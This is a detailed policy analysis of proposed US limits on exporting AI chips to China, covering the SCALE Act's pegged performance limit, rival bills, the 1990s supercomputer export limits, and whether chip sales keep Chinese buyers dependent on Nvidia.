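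The bar on lowering the limit reasonably serves the "business stability" promised in the bill's statement of policy, since a company that has ordered chips from a factory needs some assurance that it can still sell them next year. But while Commerce can correct a limit that is too low at the next reset, one that is too high stays until Chinese chips catch up with it. Suppose Commerce has a one-in-four chance each year of wrongly finding that a fast chip passes the production test, and that these mistakes are independent. Without the bar, the limit would be too high in about one year in four. With it, the chance that the limit is too high reaches 58 percent by the third year (1 − 0.75³). Letting Commerce withdraw a limit based on a mistaken estimate, with some months' notice, would solve most of the problem.

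### Who gains from a wrong estimate

The largest errors are likely to be in the production test, because Huawei publishes its chips' specifications but not how many it makes. If Commerce overestimates the output of a fast model, that model may pass the test and raise the limit. If it underestimates output, a slower model sets the limit, or no model does and sales stop. Errors in estimating demand have the opposite effect. The bill has Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence report on supply together, but leaves the demand estimate to the Secretary of Commerce alone. A Secretary who wanted a particular result could adjust the demand estimate more easily than the supply estimate, because nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would buy if they could.

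Official estimates have already risen from the 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 that Lutnick gave a Senate committee to the "few million" 910Cs for 2026 that officials reportedly considered before approving the H200. If demand is 3.6 million chips, a model needs an output of 900,000 to pass, so it would fail on the first figure and pass easily on the second. The low figure suggested the controls were working, and the high one supported selling the H200. They are forecasts for different years, so the gap doesn't prove anyone distorted them. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the first was much too low and the second much too high.

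Nvidia would gain from a high estimate, which would let it export better chips. Huawei wants customers to think its chips are fast, but each improvement it announced would let in stronger American competition. For example, if the 960PR's other speeds are unchanged, Huawei's doubling of the chip's 4-bit speed would alone raise the limit from 17,600 to 35,200, enough to allow Nvidia's B30A, at about 27,000. Huawei could protect its home market by leaving such features off its data sheets. It could also spread its output over so many models that none passed the production test, which would stop American sales altogether.

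Beijing would mostly gain from a high estimate. It can already keep American chips out when it wants to, as it did with the H200, so a loose US limit would give it a choice with little downside. It objects to tighter limits. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its reaction in July to a plan to add three China-focused export control measures to the US defence bill. Beijing can easily publicise an impressive specification, but it would find it harder to persuade foreign intelligence agencies that a factory makes hundreds of thousands of chips when it doesn't.

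A pegged limit would also give analysts at US agencies who want to restrict sales a reason to play down China's progress, because a warning that Huawei is advancing would loosen the controls. Normally such a warning is an argument for tightening them. Commerce both promotes and controls American exports, and its leaders' view of sales to China has changed several times since 2025.

The bill's aggregate cap partly offsets these incentives, because a higher estimate of Chinese output also brings China closer to 5 percent of the US total. An official who wanted more sales would need a high estimate of output for the production test and a low one for the cap, but both should come from the same report.

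### What a published limit reveals

The bill requires Commerce to publish the metrics, but doesn't explicitly require it to publish the limit or the report behind it. Exporters would need to know the limit, though, and the House Select Committee on China promotes the bill as "predictable". Once the limit is public, anyone can divide it by 1.1 to get the figure for the Chinese chip it is based on. For example, a limit of 13,728 gives 12,480, which identifies the 910C.

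Chinese officials would learn that Commerce believes Huawei makes enough 910Cs, with dies fabricated in China, to meet a quarter of demand. They would learn nothing about the chip itself. Since they can find out the true number, they could tell whether the American estimate was badly wrong. An announcement that no Chinese chip had passed would be just as informative. Either announcement would disclose fairly little compared with the report to Congress, which would contain quarterly estimates of China's hardware for every metric.

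Commerce could hide which chip it used as the benchmark by not revealing its margin. A TPP limit of 8,800, for example, could be 110 percent of a 950's TPP or about 71 percent of a 910C's. But then outside analysts could not check the choice. Their checks would be useful because the limit is so hard to lower that mistakes need to be found early.

### Three rules over the same years

In his August letter, Moolenaar contrasted his proposal with selling China a chip that had "a 50% reduction from the leading edge". The table compares three limits: the existing fixed threshold of 4,800 TPP, half the TPP of America's best chip, and 110 percent of the TPP of the best chip China makes in quantity. For America's best chip, the table uses Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 54,000, in the first column and Rubin Ultra for late 2028. Epoch AI's figures imply a TPP of about 144,000 for Rubin, and Rubin Ultra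 may have up to twice that.

| | Late 2026 | Late 2028: China stalls | Late 2028: Huawei meets its roadmap | Late 2028: China matches Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's best chip | 54,000 | 288,000 | 288,000 | 288,000 |
| China's best chip | 12,480 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 144,000 |
| Fixed limit | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Half of America's best | 27,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| 110 percent of China's best | 13,728 | 8,800 | 35,200 | 158,400 |

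The late 2026 column assumes that the 910C passes the production test. In the second column, Huawei runs out of foreign parts for the 910C, fails to make the 960 in quantity and is left with the 950. The pegged limit would stay at 13,728 in that case because the rule bars lowering it. The last column is far beyond anything Huawei has announced.

A limit set at half of America's best is the loosest rule in every column but the last, and the further China falls behind, the more the limit exceeds China's best chip. American companies could now sell chips with 2.2 times the TPP of China's best, or 18 times if China stalled. The rule does at least use public information about American products, so nobody has to estimate Chinese output.

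A fixed limit needs no estimate either, and it keeps exported American chips well below Chinese ones. The limit is 38 percent of China's best chip now and would be 15 percent if Huawei met its roadmap. By then, few Chinese companies would want a chip that complied, unless it was much better on something the rule didn't measure. Officials would eventually have to raise the limit, as they did repeatedly with computers in the 1990s, and find a principle for choosing the new number.

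The pegged limit stays close to China's best chip in each column, apart from the effects of delay and the rule against lowering it. It is stricter than a limit set at half the TPP of the best American chip as long as the best Chinese chip has less than 45 percent of the American chip's TPP (0.5 ÷ 1.1). That share is now about 23 percent and would fall to 11 percent by late 2028 on the two companies' roadmaps, so the pegged limit should remain much stricter for the next few years. If China caught up, the pegged limit would become the loosest of the three, which is consistent with its rationale.

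The first large change under a pegged limit could come quite soon. If Huawei's 960DT passed the production test, the limits would be a TPP of 17,600, a memory bandwidth of 10,560 gigabytes per second and an interconnect bandwidth of about 2,420 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within all three. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, sales of the H200, by then more than three years old, could become possible again in January 2028, subject to the aggregate cap and the bill's other conditions. But Huawei's output may be spread over too many models for the 960DT to pass that early.

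### The SAFE Chips Act

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act (U.S. Congress, *S. 3374*, 2025) with four other senators on 4 December 2025. According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025), the bill would require Commerce to refuse licences for advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for at least 30 months. It was meant to stop the administration from loosening the rules, and it covers chips more powerful than those the four countries could then obtain, which for China meant chips more powerful than roughly the H20.

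The freeze would have lasted until June 2028 if Congress had passed the bill that month, and would last until June 2029 if it passed the bill now. The H20 has 19 percent of the 910C's TPP and would have 7 percent of the 960PR's, so the freeze is equivalent to the fixed limit in the table, set about half as high. The freeze makes sense for anyone who thinks that estimates of Chinese output are too unreliable to use and that selling too much is worse than selling too little.

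The bill includes no principle for setting the limit afterwards. According to Ricketts's summary, the executive branch could update the technical parameters "as it sees fit", and The Jerusalem Post reports that Commerce would only have to brief Congress a month before a change took effect. A later administration could therefore adopt any of the three rules.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) two weeks after the SAFE Chips Act, with Moolenaar among its six cosponsors. The bill requires a licence for chips above the existing TPP and performance density thresholds. It also covers any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined bandwidth of at least 1,700. The H20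 would need a licence because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, although its TPP is too low to meet the existing thresholds.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led a Senate version in April 2026. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps those thresholds and adds a class of restricted chips for which Commerce must refuse every application. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its performance density is 21 or more and its TPP is at least 1,600. Chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 are restricted at a TPP of 4,800, or less if their performance density is high enough.

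The H200 falls outside the restricted class, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4. The B30A and any new chip that Nvidia designed to fit a pegged limit would fall inside it, even if the new chip had a TPP of only 8,800. If Congress passed both this version and the SCALE Act, American companies could sell only older chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 21,000, however good Chinese chips became. A limit that follows Huawei's progress would then do little except delay sales of the H200.

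Both versions would cancel existing licences and require Commerce to refuse all new ones until 14 days after it sends Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could end this first ban quickly or prolong it indefinitely. The restrictions last longer. In the Senate version they have no end date, but Commerce may change the thresholds that determine which chips they cover 24 months after it submits the strategy, if a majority of an interagency committee agrees. Press accounts of a "two-year" ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips appear to refer to this 24-month period.

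For chips that remain eligible for a licence, Commerce must send each application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that the sale won't reduce the US lead in total computing power. Mast's original bill also gave Congress a fast procedure for passing a joint resolution to block a sale. His June 2026 House amendment keeps the joint resolution but drops the fast procedure, and the Senate version has only the waiting period. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. This requirement avoids the constitutional problem with the SCALE Act's committee objections, but it means a resolution would rarely stop a sale the president wanted.

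The strategy must assess China's chip output and capabilities, compare them with those of the United States and its allies, and analyze what China could achieve with only its own chips. The SCALE Act relies on much the same information, but the strategy's findings would inform Congress without automatically moving the limit, so an error would do less damage. Mast's original bill assigned the assessment to the Director of National Intelligence. The later versions have Commerce write it in coordination with the Director, which gives the department that approves the sales more influence over the assessment.

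### The 2027 defence bill

In July 2026, senators put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. According to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, this version shortened the ban on Blackwell chips from two years to 18 months. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's bill had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. Support for the chip measures grew in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) lists four bills that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass, not including the SCALE Act.

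The measures now seem likely to reach the president. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of them up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Tim Scott's approval on 3 December was the last one needed to add all three bills to the package, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Faisal relies partly on Bloomberg, which expected the package within days.

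As of 5 December, congressional leaders do not appear to have released the final text. In Faisal's account, the package bans sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to review other advanced chip sales, and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. None of these measures is a pegged limit. The final text could still include one, but the SCALE Act's lack of progress makes that unlikely.

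If the ban begins when the president signs the bill this month, its 18 months will end around June 2028. If the 18 months start with Commerce's strategy, as in Banks's bill, the ban will last longer. By June 2028, on Huawei's schedule, the 960PR will have been on sale for most of a year with a TPP of up to 32,000, well above the 21,000 at which Banks's bill bans American chips. Once the ban ends, officials could change the thresholds. Banks's version would let them tie the thresholds to Chinese chips by regulation, provided they found no harm to national security and the interagency committee agreed.

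## Earlier export limits tied to what rivals could make

A pegged limit rests on the idea that there is little point in withholding what a rival already has. Congress wrote this idea into export law during the Cold War as a test called foreign availability, which companies could invoke for one product at a time. In the 1990s the executive branch applied similar reasoning to supercomputers and raised the performance limit on their export almost a thousandfold in eleven years.

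### The foreign availability test

The test is in part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It covers only items that the United States controls for national security reasons, and an item must meet four criteria:

- It is available in fact. For China, this means that China produces it or can get it from a third country.
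- It comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- It is comparable in quality to the American item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.
- It exists in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective. For China and other "controlled countries", that means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential.

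Anyone may ask BIS at any time to assess whether it should stop controlling an item. A company that has been refused a licence has 90 days to request an assessment of that sale. The Secretary of Commerce and the committees of industry and government experts that advise the department can also start an assessment. Useful evidence includes catalogues, sales receipts, eyewitness reports and proof that a foreign factory has the item in serial production. Once BIS accepts a company's petition, the Secretary has four months to decide.

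If the Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce must remove the national security control or approve the disputed licence, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse the licence. It must also remove the control on similar items that are no more capable, so a finding about one product works much like a pegged limit for a whole class. Commerce must still refuse the licence if the sale itself would defeat the control, and a licence approved on these grounds covers only the quantity in the application.

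The president can override a finding for six months, and for up to twelve more if talks with the source country to end the availability are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS must drop the control. This procedure makes sense when the source is an ally that might agree to stop selling, but if Huawei were the source, the president would have to ask Beijing to stop Huawei from supplying China.

### Military needs or a quarter of demand

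The SCALE Act's production test requires a chip's output to meet a quarter of all demand, while the older test considers only military needs. Suppose, for illustration, that China's military needed 100,000 accelerators. The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would cover that need four times over, regardless of how many chips Chinese internet companies wanted. Under the bill, the same output would fail if total demand exceeded 1.72 million chips.

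Military need is a hard standard to apply to AI chips, because armed forces can use models that civilian companies trained on civilian hardware. Officials could defend an estimate of that need as low as a few thousand chips or close to the whole country's demand. The bill avoids this problem by counting all buyers.

However, a control may still be working when the 25 percent test is met. If a chip meets only a quarter of demand, many buyers may still go without, and American chips of the same quality could add a lot to China's supply. The older test directly addresses whether further exports would make a significant difference, though only to the military.

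If an item passes the foreign availability test, Commerce must normally loosen its controls, and if it fails, the existing control stays in place. Under the SCALE Act, Commerce may approve sales if a Chinese chip passes the bill's test, but must refuse every application if none does. The bill also makes it very hard to lower a limit, whereas the older rules let BIS reconsider a finding when the evidence changes.

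### The test's legal status

The Bureau of Industry and Security still had part 768 on its website in June 2026 but had not kept it up to date. The part's list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Bulgaria and Romania, which are now NATO allies. It also allows four months for review by CoCom, the Western export control group that dissolved in 1994.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the petition procedure in Part 768. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed nearly all of that law, including this requirement, but kept existing regulations such as Part 768 in force until the government changes them. The 2018 act states that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items widely available abroad, but it has no comparable petition procedure.

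A petition from Nvidia would face another obstacle, because part 768 covers only national security controls and BIS controls AI chips mainly for regional stability, which it treats as a foreign policy reason. BIS could probably reject the petition without comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

### The two bounds for supercomputers

The government's approach to supercomputers was closer to the SCALE Act's, because it set a general performance limit and revised it. From 1991 it measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like total processing performance, MTOPS is a theoretical rating that accounts for the length of the numbers a machine works on.

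In 1995 the Commerce Department funded a Stanford University study of where to set the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) began with three premises: some important military problems could be solved only with powerful computers, hostile countries were capable of pursuing those problems, and the computers had features that made their export controllable. If any premise failed, the policy would be unnecessary or unworkable.

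Goodman and colleagues then looked for a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound was the performance of the best computer that hostile countries already had or that the United States could not realistically keep from them. A pegged limit depends only on the computers a rival makes itself, but in 1995 these were much weaker than the Western computers that were impossible to control. China's Galaxy-II, which passed state testing in 1992, ran at 400 million operations per second, roughly 400 MTOPS. The lower bound they chose was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

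Servers from companies such as Silicon Graphics set that bound. They were small, dealers sold them, and customers could upgrade them without the manufacturer's help. A two-processor model cost $128,000 and was below the export limit at the time, but a buyer could expand it to 18 processors. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable two years after launch.

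For the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked engineers to name the least powerful computer that could do each job. They had three months to review about 700 military applications and could interview the people behind only a small fraction of them. One group of applications, which included acoustic sensor development and radar imaging, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000 MTOPS.

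A defensible limit had to satisfy:

lower bound ≤ limit < upper bound

In 1995 that left a range from roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. The paper projected that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing needs of existing applications would not rise with the lower bound and might fall as software improved.

Once the lower bound passed 7,000, export limits could no longer control the first group of applications, and the next group, at 10,000, would set a new upper bound. A valid range could therefore exist as long as any important application remained above the lower bound, even though the limit protected fewer of them over time. Goodman and colleagues found that most of these applications had already fallen below the lower bound, including the basic computing needed to design a working nuclear weapon.

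Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they concluded that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding extremely important applications that hostile countries were likely to pursue effectively and that enforceable limits on computing would severely hold back.

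### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

| Date | MTOPS | What the figure governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | the same definition |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | licences for military buyers in China, Russia and similar countries |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | licences for civilian buyers there |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | licences for civilian buyers there |
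| August 2000 | 28,000 | licences for all buyers there |
| 2001 | 85,000 | licences for all buyers there |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | licences for all buyers there |

The 1995 study was much of the basis for the limits that took effect in January 1996. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was at the top of its recommended range. The military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was well below the lower bound, at a level where the study had warned that controls would fail. A later government review, described in guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, found that computers of 2,000 MTOPS would soon be on sale in the tens of thousands. The national security agencies also concluded that "no definitive line" separated levels of computing power by their military use. Without such a line there is no clear upper bound, so the limit rises as more powerful computers become impossible to control.

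In August 2000, for example, the administration raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. It based this expectation on the computer industry's forecasts. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. In effect, the government was now manually indexing the limit to the products American companies planned to sell.

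Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), repeatedly criticised these decisions. The law required the president to assess every significant military use of computers up to the new limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August report covered only 22 of the 172 known uses and did not explain how any of them would affect US security. Forty-seven of the 172 uses ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government had just released from licensing for civilian buyers.

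Those counts probably overstate the capabilities the change gave away, because they record the computers that American users had, which may have been more powerful than the work required. But the government could not say what those capabilities were. GAO's *Export Controls* had noted in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not established how countries of concern might use such computers or what performance they would need.

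The next large increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, met the same objection. The administration justified it mainly by forecasting that machines with 32 Intel processors would soon be on the market in large numbers. GAO reviewed the increase in *Export Controls* (2002) and, according to IT World Canada, found it "not adequately justified" and too dependent on evidence from industry associations.

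### Why networked processors undermined the measure

The limits applied to single computers, but buyers could connect several. By August 2000 the industry was about to release a processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS, and five of those ratings add up to more than the new limit of 28,000. Buyers could build such a system from ordinary components, and research groups had already connected such components into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

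That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS could not necessarily do everything a single machine with that rating could. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues excluded clusters when they set their lower bound because the networks connecting separate computers were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters worked well when a problem split into independent parts, but they did poorly at weather prediction and other work in which processors constantly exchange data. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

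Even so, MTOPS did not account for how quickly a computer could retrieve data from memory, and it was inaccurate when applied to clusters. Experts at a Pentagon-sponsored meeting in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and expected the gap to grow. Commerce's advisers examined three replacements, but none solved the problem of clusters.

Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) reports that the Pentagon recommended replacing limits based solely on processing power with controls on software. The government kept hardware limits but switched from MTOPS to a new formula in 2006.

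### What carries over to AI chips

Buyers can still combine permitted chips to get more computing power than the limit allows in any one chip, as Tencent did with the H20. They could do the same under a pegged limit, however well Commerce chose the benchmark, so limiting performance without limiting quantity would repeat the mistake of the 1990s.

The supply of chips is very different now, however. Indian, Chinese and Russian engineers built their parallel computers largely from processors that Western companies sold on the open market. India did so partly because it resented the conditions attached to American supercomputers. Export controls now cover the processors themselves, and a few companies make the best ones and their essential parts. Three companies, for example, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Huawei can network its chips together, but this does not relieve the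 shortages of memory and good silicon.

Individual chips are still hard to track despite this concentration. An H200 is uncontrollable by the 1995 study's criteria because it is small, resellers trade it, and Nvidia has sold far too many to track. Controls also failed at the factory when TSMC made chiplets that reached Huawei. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, and obtaining that many secretly is much harder than smuggling a few. The lower bound for AI chips therefore depends on quantity as well as performance.

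In the 1990s, American companies could help raise the export limit for China by selling so many computers elsewhere that nobody could track them. The SCALE Act has a clear advantage over those earlier limits because it counts only chips designed and fabricated in countries of concern, so neither Nvidia's sales nor smuggling would raise the limit directly.

The bill sets no upper bound on chip performance, though. If Huawei mass-produced a chip powerful enough for some dangerous use, the bill would allow American companies to add to the supply, subject to its cap on total compute. That may be reasonable if China already has enough chips for that use, but the production test doesn't establish that. An upper bound for a single AI chip would also be hard to define, because training a model takes a certain total amount of arithmetic, which weaker chips can supply if there are more of them or they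 run for longer. An upper bound on China's total computing power would make more sense, but the bill does not derive its 5 percent cap from the needs of any particular military use.

Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year, as the SCALE Act would require. They thought officials could update the lower bound cheaply from sales literature, the trade press and manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they had sold. Estimating Huawei's output, by contrast, requires intelligence on its factories and suppliers.

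The 1995 study also warned against fine distinctions between machines, because better software could make up for a difference of tens of percentage points in their ratings, which is more than the SCALE Act's 10 percent margin.

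## Whether sales keep China dependent on US chips

In the 1990s, officials limited computer exports to keep military capabilities from rivals. The SCALE Act has a second purpose, to keep Chinese AI companies dependent on American chips. If that worked, sales up to the limit would weaken Huawei and might be worth making even if they added to China's computing power.

### The argument for selling

The argument is that when a Chinese company buys American AI chips instead of Huawei's, Huawei loses revenue and feedback from that company's engineers about faults in its chips. The policy statement in the U.S. House of Representatives bill explicitly calls for limiting adversaries' ability to "indigenize" AI hardware, partly by crowding their own makers out of the market.

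Software also gives Nvidia's customers a reason to buy from it again. Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools for programming its chips, doesn't run on an Ascend without changes. Each new CUDA user also adds to the supply of ready-made code and trained engineers, which makes CUDA more attractive to the next company. In August 2026, Nvidia warned investors that its difficulty selling to Chinese data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

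David Sacks, the former White House adviser, extends this argument to the rest of the world. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to reject the bill and quotes his fear that in five years the Global South will run on Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's models.

Supporters also cite the revenue from sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Moolenaar had accepted in 2025 that sales to China help pay for the next generation of American chips. Reliance on American chips also gives Washington leverage, which Sacks wanted to preserve, because a country that depends on them would be harmed if Washington withheld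 them.

### A buyer's choice at three margins

Suppose a Chinese company is choosing between an Ascend and an American chip rated 10 percent faster, equally fast or 10 percent slower. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for an estimated $2.56 billion, which puts the price of an Ascend at about $16,000.

The useful work a chip does depends on its software as well as its rating. Huawei's 910C has 79 percent of an H100's rating, but it does 60 percent of an H100's work according to DeepSeek and about 90 percent in Huawei's own tests. The table applies both estimates to a $16,000 Ascend and assumes that the American chip does as much work relative to its rating as an H100 does.

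| American chip's rating | Work relative to the Ascend, DeepSeek's estimate | Work relative to the Ascend, Huawei's tests | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent better | 1.45 | 0.96 | $15,400 to $23,100 |
| Equal | 1.31 | 0.88 | $14,000 to $21,000 |
| 10 percent worse | 1.18 | 0.79 | $12,600 to $18,900 |

Changing the bill's margin by ten points moves the highest acceptable price by $1,400 to $2,100. Switching between the competing estimates of how well Ascends perform moves it by $6,300 to $7,700, so the quality of Huawei's software matters far more than the margin.

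Taxes also matter more than the margin. If the 25 percent tariff on the H200 applied to this chip and Nvidia passed it on in full, a $16,000 price would rise to $20,000. On DeepSeek's estimate, $20,000 would still be worth paying for a chip better than or equal to China's best, but not for one 10 percent worse. On Huawei's figures, it would be too much for any of the three.

The cost per chip of rewriting software depends mostly on how many chips the buyer has. If moving from CUDA to Ascend took $20 million of engineers' time, a company with 1,000 chips would pay $20,000 a chip, more than the price of the chip. DeepSeek would pay $125 a chip, based on the reported size of its order. CUDA therefore locks in small buyers much more than large ones. One Chinese university agreed in October 2026 to pay 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) apiece for two H200s, more than five times the price of a 950PR,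 according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). A university buying two cards has little reason to learn a new programming system to save money, though the H200 is also a much better chip.

Reliability matters most for training, because one failed chip can stop a job running on thousands. If a cluster stops twice a day and loses an hour each time, it loses 8 percent of its output, nearly as much as the bill's margin. During inference, a failed chip interrupts only the requests it was handling. A company that wants to train models might therefore prefer an American chip even if it is rated 10 percent below the Ascend.

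Finally, the choice depends on how soon the chips arrive. Over a three-year life, a chip that is 10 percent worse loses about three and a half months' output. All else being equal, a buyer who would wait longer than that for an Ascend should take the worse chip now. Waiting is expensive at present. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports DeepSeek's calculation that one 950DT brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. A card bringing in that much around the clock would earn back $16,000 in under six weeks, before the cost of electricity, staff and the rest of the server.

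While Ascends are scarce, most buyers would probably take the American chip at any of the three margins. If Huawei could deliver immediately, a large company buying chips for inference might well choose the Ascend unless the American chip was clearly better or cheaper. The difference between 90 and 110 percent would affect many orders only in that case.

Recent orders suggest that Chinese companies will accept much less powerful Nvidia chips in a shortage. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, an Nvidia chip for powerful desktop computers, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million. The chip is much less powerful than Nvidia's data-centre products but complies with US export rules.

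Real demand is surely lower than six million, because Nvidia told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested, and customers who expect a small share tend to ask for too much. Even so, companies with access to the best Chinese chips want a great many inferior American ones. Nvidia blamed "outdated" US curbs for the rush (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). The orders also weaken a common argument for a generous margin, that nobody in China will buy an American chip unless it beats Huawei's.

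### What Beijing allows

Chinese companies do not make this choice freely. Beijing told them not to buy the H20 in 2025 and later restricted the H200 too.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, a third of the number reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

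This policy protects Huawei's market where its chips already work fairly well, and lets in American chips where Huawei's don't. That undermines the plan to crowd Huawei out, because buyers would mostly use imports for tasks that have no good Chinese alternative. But the policy is also good evidence that China still depends on American chips for training, since Beijing wants self-sufficiency and could have refused every H200, yet let some in.

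Unofficial prices also suggest that Ascends are not a full substitute for Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne adds that servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These are only a rough guide, because they are asking prices from one person familiar with the market.

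The SCALE Act's policy statement could make Beijing more restrictive, because Chinese officials who already worry about dependence could quote it when refusing import permits. A pegged limit without that language would allow the same sales and provoke less resistance.

### Customers or capacity

Huawei loses an order to Nvidia only if Huawei could have filled it. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, buying American chips gives a Chinese company more computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

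Nearly all the evidence from 2026 suggests that Huawei is short of capacity because its memory and silicon are limited. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Huawei's Xu said that Ascend output fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to make more chips faster. Another senior Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said China's advanced factories could not meet demand for both phone and AI chips.

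Huawei's chip prices have also risen. 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reports that quotes for the 950DT rose 20 to 50 percent in two months, and that the 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The main cause was the cost of memory, but Huawei could hardly have passed on an increase that large if it were short of customers. DeepSeek's order alone equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

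A simple calculation shows how many American chips it would take to crowd anyone out:

Chinese makers' sales = the smaller of their output and the demand left over after imports

Suppose Huawei and Cambricon make 1.8 million chips and Chinese companies want 3.6 million, as in the highest demand estimate used for the production test. If American and Chinese chips substitute one for one, the first 1.8 million imports would fill unmet demand, and Huawei and Cambricon would lose sales only after that. The bill would never allow exports on that scale, because of its 5 percent cap on China's total stock of AI hardware. Crowding out Chinese makers would therefore require the very large sales that the cap is meant to prevent.

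Imports could still hurt Huawei by lowering its prices. If enough American chips had arrived to hold the 950PR at 60,000 yuan, Huawei and its distributors would have earned 20,000 yuan less on each one. The total loss would be 15 billion yuan a year, or more than $2 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 chips. This is an upper estimate, since much of the price increase covered the cost of memory and Huawei did not sell every chip at the later price. But even half that loss would leave Huawei less to spend on research and on securing scarce memory. This is a stronger argument for sales than the one about lost orders, though supporters of sales seldom make it.

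They could also argue that the shortage will end. The CSIS commentary predicted that Chinese makers would meet domestic demand and soon compete with American companies around the world. If that happens, Nvidia will need to have kept its Chinese customers. The timing is a problem for this argument, because Huawei still has no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to Xu.

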